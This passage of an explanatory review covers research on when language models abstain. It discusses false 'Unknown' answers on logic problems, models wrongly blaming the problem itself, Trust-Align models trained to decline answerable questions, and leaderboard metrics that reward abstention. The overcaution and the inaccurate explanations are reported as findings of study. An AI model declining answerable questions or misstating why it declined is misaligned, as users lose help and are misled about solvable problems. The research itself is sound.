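Some abstentions were clearly false. One FLD problem asked whether "Kendra is presidential" followed from a list of facts. When "Unknown" was not an answer option, GPT-5.4-nano linked five of the facts into a proof and answered correctly. When it was, the model worked out that it needed to prove that a certain greenbottle "is a thirstiness", noticed that no fact stated this directly, and stopped. The option seems to have made the model stop looking for a proof sooner.

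A second example is less convincing. The premises of a FOLIO problem imply that Jack is human, and that he is either a human or a phone, so he can't be an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano didn't work out that Jack must be human. It reasoned only that nothing in the premises made him an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues say this reasoning supports the correct answer, "False". But failing to prove a statement doesn't prove it false. With two options, a model can answer "False" because it found no proof, and be marked right partly by luck.

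### What the models gave as the reason

After abstaining, each model had to choose between two explanations: the problem was too difficult and the model had given up, or the information was insufficient for anyone to answer. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, and were wrong each time because every problem had an answer.

Ling and colleagues treat this as a failure of introspection. But the original instruction had already presented the third option as meaning that the conclusion was undetermined, so a model that blamed the problem was repeating its first answer. Neither explanation fit a model that had looked for a proof, found none and concluded that none existed. The result does show that these abstentions were claims about the problem rather than admissions of ignorance, so someone who believed them would give up on a solvable problem.

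The models chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct. They chose it 85.1% of the time on 600 further problems whose conclusions were undetermined, compared with 34.5% on the problems that had an answer. They also declined more often as the proofs got longer, as one would expect if they were uncertain, although they could still decline more than 20% of problems that needed only one to three steps.

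### Did the models reach the answer and then override it?

Ling and colleagues argue that the models' reasoning and middle layers contain the correct answer, but the later layers replace it with "Unknown". To test the reasoning, they had DeBERTa, a smaller language model, judge whether each argument the models wrote supported the conclusion, contradicted it or left it open. Adding "Unknown" as a possible answer lowered the models' accuracy by almost 20 points, but the share of arguments from which DeBERTa failed to recover the right answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

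That average covers all the problems, including those the models answered. On the problems they declined, DeBERTa classified 40.6% of the arguments as supporting the right answer, 37.4% as supporting the opposite answer, and 22% as noncommittal. Of the arguments that took a side, 52% supported the correct answer, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The researchers accept that this can't show that the models had the answer. The method is also biased towards finding a verdict, because it splits a long argument into overlapping pieces and uses the piece with the strongest evidence for either side. An argument that considers "True" and then abandons it could be counted as supporting "True".

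The layer-by-layer analysis used three versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, and the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer to see which word the model would favour if it stopped there. Adding the option made "Unknown" much more probable relative to the other answers, but mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The increase was largest in the version trained on example replies, smaller in the version with no such training, and very small in the one trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

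This shows where "Unknown" becomes probable, but the researchers did not read "True" or "False" from the middle layers. They inferred that the right answer was there because the models could often give it later. A model that settles on all its answers late would also show a late rise. The scores for "Unknown" were similar on problems the models declined and problems they got wrong even without the option, so the scores do little to identify the false abstentions.

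Repeating the question also doesn't show whether a model declines out of fixed habit or because it repeatedly fails to solve the problem. When the researchers asked three more times, the models declined again all three times for 66.1% of the problems, compared with the 8.2% expected if each abstention were an independent draw. This rules out random noise but is consistent with both explanations.

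### Where the effect almost disappears

The same models rarely chose "Unknown" when it was offered as a fifth choice on questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and logical reasoning. No model declined more than 7.4% of the questions in any collection, and adding the choice lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

On LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service examinations, the models rarely declined even when they didn't know the answer. GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% of the questions right. With four choices per question, that implies it knew about 34% of the answers, and it guessed at nearly all the rest, since it declined only 5.6% of the questions. On FLD, it could solve 24% of the questions and declined 69.4%, which is nearly all of those it couldn't solve.

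The instructions may matter more than the question format. The true-or-false prompt included "undetermined" as a possible verdict, whereas the four-choice prompt just listed "Unknown" after the other options. Multiple choice doesn't prevent abstention, since GPT-4o declined more than half of a set of multiple-choice questions when the prompt used by Kumaran and colleagues included a warning that some might have no correct option.

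The effect of instruction training on abstention also depends on model size. In Google's Gemma 4 family, training the two smaller models to follow instructions made them both more accurate and more likely to choose "Unknown". On FLD, their abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two larger models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the training still improved accuracy but changed abstention much less, partly because the larger models already declined more often than the smaller ones before this training.

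These results may also not apply to the public versions of the commercial models. A partner company provided access to the models and required their makers to run them on its hardware. Ling and colleagues warn that this made the models perform very differently from the public versions, and say they are looking into it.

### When developers train a model to decline

False abstentions also occur on questions that a model could answer from documents it has been given. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. With each question, they gave the models five passages from a March 2025 version of a fan-written encyclopedia. That version contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about things added to the game later, such as copper horse armor, so a model without that information should decline to answer them.

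Most ordinary models rarely declined an answerable question. The average rate was 2.7% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. On unanswerable questions, they admitted they didn't have the answer only 56.4% of the time, so answering too readily was the more common fault. The imbalance was greater without the passages, when the models got about 24% of the answerable questions right but declined only 9.4% of them.

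One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, which declined 21.3% of the answerable questions when its reasoning mode was off. One was which mob (a creature in the game) makes a cave spider run away. According to the top passage, cave spiders "are scared of armadillos", but the model replied that the context didn't contain the answer.

Switching on this model's reasoning mode gives a rough forced-answer test, because the underlying network stays the same. With reasoning on, the model declined only 4.0% of the answerable questions. For every 100 questions, it attempted about 17 more and its score rose by about 13 points, so roughly three-quarters of the extra attempts succeeded. Some of those successes may have come from the reasoning itself rather than from a greater willingness to answer. The model also correctly declined fewer of the unanswerable questions, 73.7% compared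 with 87.7% without reasoning.

Two Trust-Align models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, had the highest rates, each declining more than half of the answerable questions. Their developers had trained them to decline unless the documents supplied an answer. Thakur and colleagues then checked how other models had done on the declined questions. The table adds accuracy on the remaining questions, calculated from the overall averages.

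| | Trust-Align 3B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions declined, out of 700 | 395 | 401 |
| Other models' accuracy on the declined questions | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| Other models' accuracy on the rest | 72% | 74% |
| Same model before abstention training, on the declined questions | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| Same model before abstention training, on the rest | 57% | 65% |

The questions Trust-Align 3B declined were only slightly harder than average, at least for models in general. The other models were nearly as accurate on them as on the full set, where they averaged 68.5%. If Trust-Align 3B had mainly declined hard questions, the other models' accuracy on those questions would have been much lower.

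That doesn't show that Trust-Align could have answered them. The comparison group includes far larger models, and a question that is easy for them may be too hard for one with 3 billion parameters. Similar average difficulty also doesn't mean that a model declined questions at random, because it could have declined those that required facts it lacked, while other models lacked different facts.

Each model's original version is a better guide to whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. The original was about 13 points less accurate on the questions its trained successor declined than on the rest, roughly twice the gap for other models at the 3-billion size. The abstentions therefore partly reflected what the model found difficult, but they did a poor job of separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Trust-Align 3B declined about 63% of the questions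 its original version got wrong and 50% of those it got right, which gives an AUROC of about 0.57. GPT-4o's choices in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment had an AUROC of 0.55.

Even this comparison probably overstates what the trained models could do. Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2% on the questions it answered, while its original version scored about 57% on the same questions. The training may have made the model slightly less accurate as well as less likely to answer. Only a test that forces Trust-Align itself to answer would show how many of the 395 it could get right.

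However, the rule the model learned can't explain most of its abstentions. Under that rule, it could reasonably decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if it could have answered without them. But the search supplied the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, leaving about 63 without it. So at least 332 of the 395 abstentions came when that passage was in the prompt.

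An abstention is weaker evidence that a question is unanswerable when the model often declines answerable ones too. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning off, declined about 250 of the unanswerable questions and 30 of the answerable ones, so about nine in ten of its abstentions were on unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B declined slightly more of the unanswerable questions, about 268, but they made up only four in ten of its abstentions. Both proportions depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, which the researchers chose.

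### What the newest models do

Larger models in Thakur and colleagues' test answered more accurately, but they weren't reliably better at stating that they lacked an answer. The newest commercial models can behave very differently even when their scores are similar. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests them on 3,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score on its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

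The leaderboard also gives a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't correct. Together, these figures show roughly how each model's replies divide. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right, so its net score of 46 means that 22% of its replies are wrong and 10% are abstentions or partial answers. The split below for Gemini 4 Carbon follows from its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. The other two rows use figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) for an earlier version of the test, whose scores aren't comparable with the current ones.

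| Per 100 questions, rounded | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50 | 8 | 42 |

Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. On the earlier version, Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, 42 and 43, but Argon left more than twice as many questions without a full answer. On the current version, Argon has the lowest hallucination rate listed, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. It therefore gets at most about 48% right, and must decline or only partly answer about half the questions.

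When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current leaders are much more likely to be right than wrong, but the figures don't measure how many of their abstentions are true. The leaderboard would show 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon whether or not it knew any of the answers to the 37 questions per 100 that it leaves without a full answer. If it had to answer them and got none right, its abstentions would all be true. If it got 12 right, about a third would be false, and it would know more of the correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 gives.

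*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes the hallucination rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses "when the model does not know the answer". But the calculation counts every reply that isn't correct as a case of not knowing, including an abstention on a question the model could have answered.

False abstentions can therefore make a model look more reliable. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 20 has a hallucination rate of 100%. If it starts declining 40 of the questions it could answer, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate falls to 33%, because those 20 are now out of 60 questions it didn't answer correctly. Its net score drops from 60 to 20, but it would drop by the same amount if the model had forgotten those 40 answers and declined for that reason.

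A model that knows little may also have a very low rate. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't correct, so it doesn't measure how many questions the model got right.

In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination another 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model with Claude Fable 5.1's results declined one more question out of every 100, and it would have answered that question correctly. It would lose 0.10 points for accuracy but gain almost exactly as much from a lower hallucination rate, so the false abstention would leave its ranking score almost unchanged.

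Slight evidence suggests that some of the newest models' abstentions are false. On the earlier version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, even though Argon scored far higher on the company's ranking of general ability. If Argon knows at least as much as the older model, it probably declined some questions it could have answered, but it may instead have learned fewer obscure facts.

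Artificial Analysis could measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer. Its published method has only one round, in which a grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a second round would cover at most about 1,100 questions. Because the questions are open-ended, the result would need little correction for guessing.

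## Does a model decline more when errors cost more?

How readily a model should decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Making up a meaning for an acronym does little harm, but making up an elevator's capacity limit could get someone hurt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples to show that the value of an answer depends on its context. Ideally, a model would decline when its chance of being right was below the level the user asked for, so it would decline more often when the user asked for more certainty.

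### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess with some chance of being right, even one in a hundred, therefore scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring shapes how models behave, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. They examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a grader might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it is unhelpful, and give 5 or 6 to a reply with factual errors.

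On the SimpleQA questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

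This second run also works as a forced-answer test, because GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had declined in the first. Its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the declined questions right (5.8 out of 63.2), so about nine in ten of its abstentions were true. GPT-4o's share of true abstentions was much lower in Kumaran and colleagues' multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, where it only had to recognise the answer.

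OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this research for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That helps only if the model decides when to abstain based on both how uncertain it is and what the user needs.

### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

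p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Declining always earns *t*, so the model should answer only when *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than *t*. If declining earns 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A penalty for errors creates the same incentive. Subtracting *t* from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t leaves the best choice unchanged, and gives

- right answer: (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1
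- abstention: (t − t)/(1 − t) = 0
- wrong answer: (0 − t)/(1 − t) = −t/(1 − t).

When *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a model that answers four questions and gets three right scores zero, the same as if it had declined all four. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at 0.9 it is 9.

A model that follows this rule will decline some questions it could have answered. With a threshold of 90%, it should decline a question it has an 85% chance of getting right, and a forced-answer test would usually count that as a false abstention even though the model did what the user asked. The rule limits how many such cases there can be, because the model's chance of getting each declined question right should be *t* or less. If forced to answer those questions, it should get at most a share *t* of them right, including lucky guesses. A model could pass that test by declining everything,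 so researchers also check whether it declines more as *t* rises.

### How four large models responded

Kalai and colleagues tested four of the leading models from late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question with no scoring rule, then with *t* set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. When *t* was 0, they told the model never to abstain. The numbers of wrong and declined replies in the table are calculated from the published scores.

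| Per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule stated: right | 71 | 49 | 49 | 37 |
| No rule stated: wrong | 28 | 44 | 47 | 30 |
| No rule stated: declined | 1 | 7 | 4 | 33 |
| Right when told never to abstain | 71 | 50 | 49 | 46 |
| Right minus wrong, no rule stated | 43 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Right minus wrong, rule stated (t = 0.5) | 46 | 18 | 22 | 14 |

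With one exception, the models declined more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule improved all four scores at a penalty of 1. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. The models still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but the scores would look the same if the models judged their chances well and applied the threshold too loosely.

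Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one of the four models that often declined to answer when the prompt stated no rule. When told never to decline, it got about 9 more questions right, so it could have correctly answered roughly 27% of the 33 questions it had declined.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With no rule stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 per 100, but also cut its right answers from 49 to 42. Anyone comparing accuracy would reject the change. Once the prompt stated the rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of declining.)

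### One line of the prompt against the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used Kalai and colleagues' wording on much smaller models. The main experiment covered 12 open checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of assistant training for each of four models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon asked them short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

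| Share of questions declined | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| The same, with the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the checkpoints' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Stating any rule made the checkpoints decline more often, but the number in the rule had little effect.

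Checkpoints that already decline 93% of questions at the lowest threshold can't decline many more. That can't be the whole explanation for the small changes, because Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have declined many more questions, yet their rates changed by only about three points.

Other changes of wording also had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, abstention was 24% when Moon expressed the rule as a penalty, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. Abstention was 55% with a line that permitted it without mentioning a threshold, and 9% with a line that only asked for a short reply. The 9% result suggests that the "I abstain" line worked by naming the option rather than by restricting the format.

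These rates depend partly on what counts as declining. Moon had another language model judge the replies. Under the original wording, more than a third of the replies the judge counted as abstentions did not decline in their first sentence. The judge agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample of these replies. A simple search for abstention phrases in the first sentence would have missed nearly all the abstentions by three of the four models.

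### Decisions that contradict each other

A model can abstain often and still follow the rule. If it puts its chance of being right below 50% on almost every question, it should decline nearly all of them at every threshold. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, so about a third of its abstentions were false. As a group, though, they did not break the rule, because 32% is below the 50% threshold.

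Moon checks each question separately for consistency. Suppose a model declines a question when the threshold is 50% but answers it when the threshold is 90%. Under the rule, the first decision means its chance of being right is at most 50% and the second means it is over 90%, so no single estimate fits both. Without the "I abstain" line, such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. With the line, they affected at most 7.6%.

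A model that shows a reversal may still be following the rule. A strict threshold could affect how the model evaluates its answer, and a small difference in the prompt can change a close decision in either direction. But random changes alone would not explain why the checkpoints declined less on average when the threshold rose.

### Telling the model its chance of being right

A model might lack a good estimate of its chances of being correct, or it might have one and fail to compare it with the threshold. To separate these problems, Moon supplied the estimate. For each of 50 questions, the model saw its own answer, the scoring rule, and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". The model then had to either give the answer or abstain.

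At 70%, the rule requires the model to answer when the threshold is 50% and decline when it is 90%. At 20% or 95%, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should not change whether the model answers. Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the probability of answering where the rule requires a change, and subtracted the reduction where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Even a model that switches gradually from declining to answering could score 0.22, if it answers half the time when the percentage equals the threshold.

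For OLMo 3, this suggests that the model failed to apply the threshold, because its choices depended heavily on the probability it was given. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so their low scores are harder to interpret.

The checkpoints did better when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. The average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Moon notes that Wu and colleagues had found the same pattern in frontier models, which made better choices when given only the decision. Some small models can therefore do the comparison but don't use it when answering a question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answers in view, yet its abstention on ordinary questions barely changed with the threshold.

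### Bigger penalties and bigger rewards

Small size can't be the only reason models ignore the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. In their test, RiskEval, they told each model the penalty for errors and asked it to state its confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions; GPQA, a graduate-level science test; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

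The penalty, *L*, ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold, L/(1 + L), ranged from 9% to 99%. The models kept answering almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made little difference. GPT-5-nano, for instance, reported an average confidence of 51% on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 or more, which require a confidence of at least 91%, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

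Overconfidence explains more of the behaviour of other models. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91% on the same exam. Judged by that confidence, answering was usually the better choice until the penalty approached 10. Wang and colleagues describe verbal confidence as often informative, but on this exam it typically differed from actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

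Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for errors. Their full method, also called I-CALM, adds to the prompt a request that the model state its confidence, a set of payoffs, and general principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each "I don't know", the model must also give its best guess, which provides a forced-answer test.

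One comparison left out the principles and changed only the reward. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an answer with probability *p* of being right earned 2*p* − 1 on average. If declining earns *r*, the model should answer only when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table gives the share of the 14,267 PopQA questions that each of two OpenAI models answered.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | GPT-5 mini answered | GPT-4o mini answered |
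|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 62.1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 61.2% |

Mentioning a small reward for declining reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered by 16 percentage points. Quadrupling the reward reduced it by only four more points, even though this raised the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile from 60% to 90%. With the larger reward, just 60% of the model's answers were correct.

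With a reward of 0.4 points for declining, increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moved the implied confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but GPT-5 mini still declined just under half of the questions it would have got wrong. When declining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the best policy was to decline everything. The model still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

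With no reward mentioned, GPT-5 mini declined 15% of the questions, and about 11% of those abstentions were false, meaning that the model's best guess was right. With a reward of 0.4 it declined 31%, and 14% of the abstentions were false. Adding the principles raised these figures to 44% and 20%. When a plain prompt just asked the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, with no mention of payoffs or confidence, it declined 71%, and 36% of the abstentions were false. The share of false abstentions rose as the model declined more often, as one would expect if it gave up its least certain answers first.

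The plain prompt affected other models very differently. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under it, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%.

### Why the experiments disagree

The best evidence that model size matters comes from comparing Kalai and colleagues' results with Moon's. Moon also gave the final version of each of the four small models 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, with the same wording of the rule. None of them declined detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four large models mostly did. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model also tracked a stated threshold better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. If size is the cause, 32 billion parameters may not be enough, since neither of Moon's two models of that size declined noticeably more as the threshold rose. But other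 differences could also explain the results, because the large models were trained differently from the small ones, and all four of Kalai and colleagues' models were built to reason before answering.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour varied between tests, however, and size doesn't explain why. It declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues stated no rule, and 1.5% when they told it never to abstain. In Zong and colleagues' payoff comparison, it declined between 15% and 35%. In Wang and colleagues' test, it was one of the models that kept answering regardless of the penalty.

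The prompts' wording may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues' prompt gave the score for "ABSTAIN" and then asked the model to "provide your best answer", which discourages declining. Both versions of their prompt included this instruction, so its effect is unknown. The prompt also left the model to work out the threshold from the penalty. This is less likely to be the problem for large models, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small check that used penalties in place of rewards.

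The tasks also differed. SimpleQA and PopQA ask for isolated facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA often require a chain of reasoning, and a model that reasons its way to a wrong answer may still be confident in it. Many models reported very high confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues also used only 128 questions from that exam at each penalty, so their test could have missed small changes in abstention.

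Despite these differences, both Zong et al. and Moon found that telling a model that it can abstain, or that abstaining earns something, has a much larger effect than changing how much it earns. A user who adds "only answer if you are 90% sure" to a prompt may therefore get more abstentions without getting answers that meet the 90% standard.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have separate software apply the threshold, withholding any answer whose estimated chance of being right is too low. The user still sees "I don't know", but it comes from the software rather than the model.

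Moon based the estimate on P(True), the probability that a model assigns to the option for "correct" when it is shown its own answer in a new chat and asked whether that answer is correct. The raw number was a poor guide, and answering only when it reached 75% did worse than declining every question. Moon therefore recalibrated it on questions with known answers. The new estimate was how often answers with a given P(True) were right, adjusted so that a higher P(True) never led to a lower estimate.

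Because each answer's estimate stays fixed, raising the threshold can only reduce coverage or leave it unchanged. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Gains are on the scale where a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores *t*.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I abstain" line: answered | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| "I abstain" line: accuracy of those answers | 82% | 84% | 81% |
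| External threshold: answered | 46% | 17% | 4% |
| External threshold: accuracy of those answers | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Gain over declining everything, "I abstain" line | 0.025 | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Gain over declining everything, external threshold | 0.092 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Gain from answering only when right | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better only at 50%, where it led to over six times as many questions being answered. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% neither method did much better or worse than declining everything. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, recalibrated P(True) was not clearly better than the small models' own decisions at picking the correct ones. The models' decisions therefore contained information about which answers to trust, but how readily the models declined barely changed with the threshold.

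Wang and colleagues applied a similar external threshold to verbal confidence that had not been recalibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, after scaling for the size of the penalty. Declining every question would have scored 0, which none of the ten models reached. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering fewer questions, and the answers that passed the threshold were still wrong too often to score better than declining.

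An external rule is not always better than a prompted model at choosing which answers to withhold. Zong and colleagues compared their full prompt with a cut-off on the model's stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same number of PopQA questions. The cut-off was slightly better for GPT-5 mini. For Llama 3 8B, it withheld 36% of the right answers, compared with about 20% under the prompt, and also let through more wrong answers.

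Recalibration needs enough questions with known answers, and they have to resemble the ones users will ask. For the final version of OLMo 3, a 75% threshold did worse than declining everything when Moon used 100 such questions, and better with 200. Moon also recalibrated on one collection and tested on the other. With estimates fitted to TriviaQA and a 75% threshold, the checkpoints answered 29% of the PopQA questions. Fewer than 75% of those answers were right, so the checkpoints did worse than if they had declined every question. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so the same P(True) probably indicates a less reliable answer there than on TriviaQA. With estimates fitted to PopQA, the checkpoints declined too often on TriviaQA, although a 50% threshold still beat the "I abstain" line.

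## Does the model distinguish a missing answer from a faulty question?

A confidence threshold can hold back answers that are probably wrong, but it is designed for questions that have a right answer, and some don't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The question can't be answered because the owner leaves out the dog's weight.

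"I don't know" and "this can't be known" call for different action. If the model lacks the answer to a sound question, the user can try a search engine, a stronger model or an expert. If the question is at fault, more searching won't help, and the user has to supply the missing detail or give up a false assumption. Models can confuse the two cases even when they abstain. In Ling and colleagues' study, models abstained on solvable problems and wrongly gave the problems themselves as the reason.

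### Confidence and faulty questions

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one confidence score could detect both problems. Wagner gave five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters equal numbers of answerable questions and questions with no definite answer, all from the SelfAware collection. The results were sorted into three classes: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered incorrectly, and unanswerable. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

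For each answer, Wagner recorded the average log-probability of its tokens and how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. One simple classifier used these two measures of confidence, and another, a probe, used the model's activations at the end of the question. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
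| Confidence: right or wrong answer | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence: answerable or unanswerable | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Probe: right or wrong answer | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Probe: answerable or unanswerable | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Confidence mostly separated right answers from wrong ones, but it barely detected unanswerable questions. On a standardised scale, Gemma's average confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions, and the last two are too close to tell apart. The probe did separate unanswerable questions, which scored −0.90 on its scale, from right and wrong answers, which scored 0.90 and 0.86.

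The low figures for confidence partly reflect how little these models know. Suppose confidence can't tell wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions, but ranks right answers above both 84% of the time. For a model that gets 42% of answerable questions right, as Llama did, the AUROC for answerability would be

0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.64,

which is close to the 0.67 in the table. For a model that gets 90% right, the same calculation gives 0.81. A more knowledgeable model could therefore look much better at spotting unanswerable questions, and still be unable to tell them from the questions it gets wrong.

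Wagner also compared rules for declining. Each rule could let through at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and half of the wrong answers. With Llama, a threshold on confidence alone kept 5 of the 16 right answers in the test set, separate thresholds on confidence and the probe kept 12, and a single score combining both signals kept 13. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a combined score can be used to decide when to decline. The score doesn't show whether the question was faulty or the model lacked the answer.

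### How much the wording gives away

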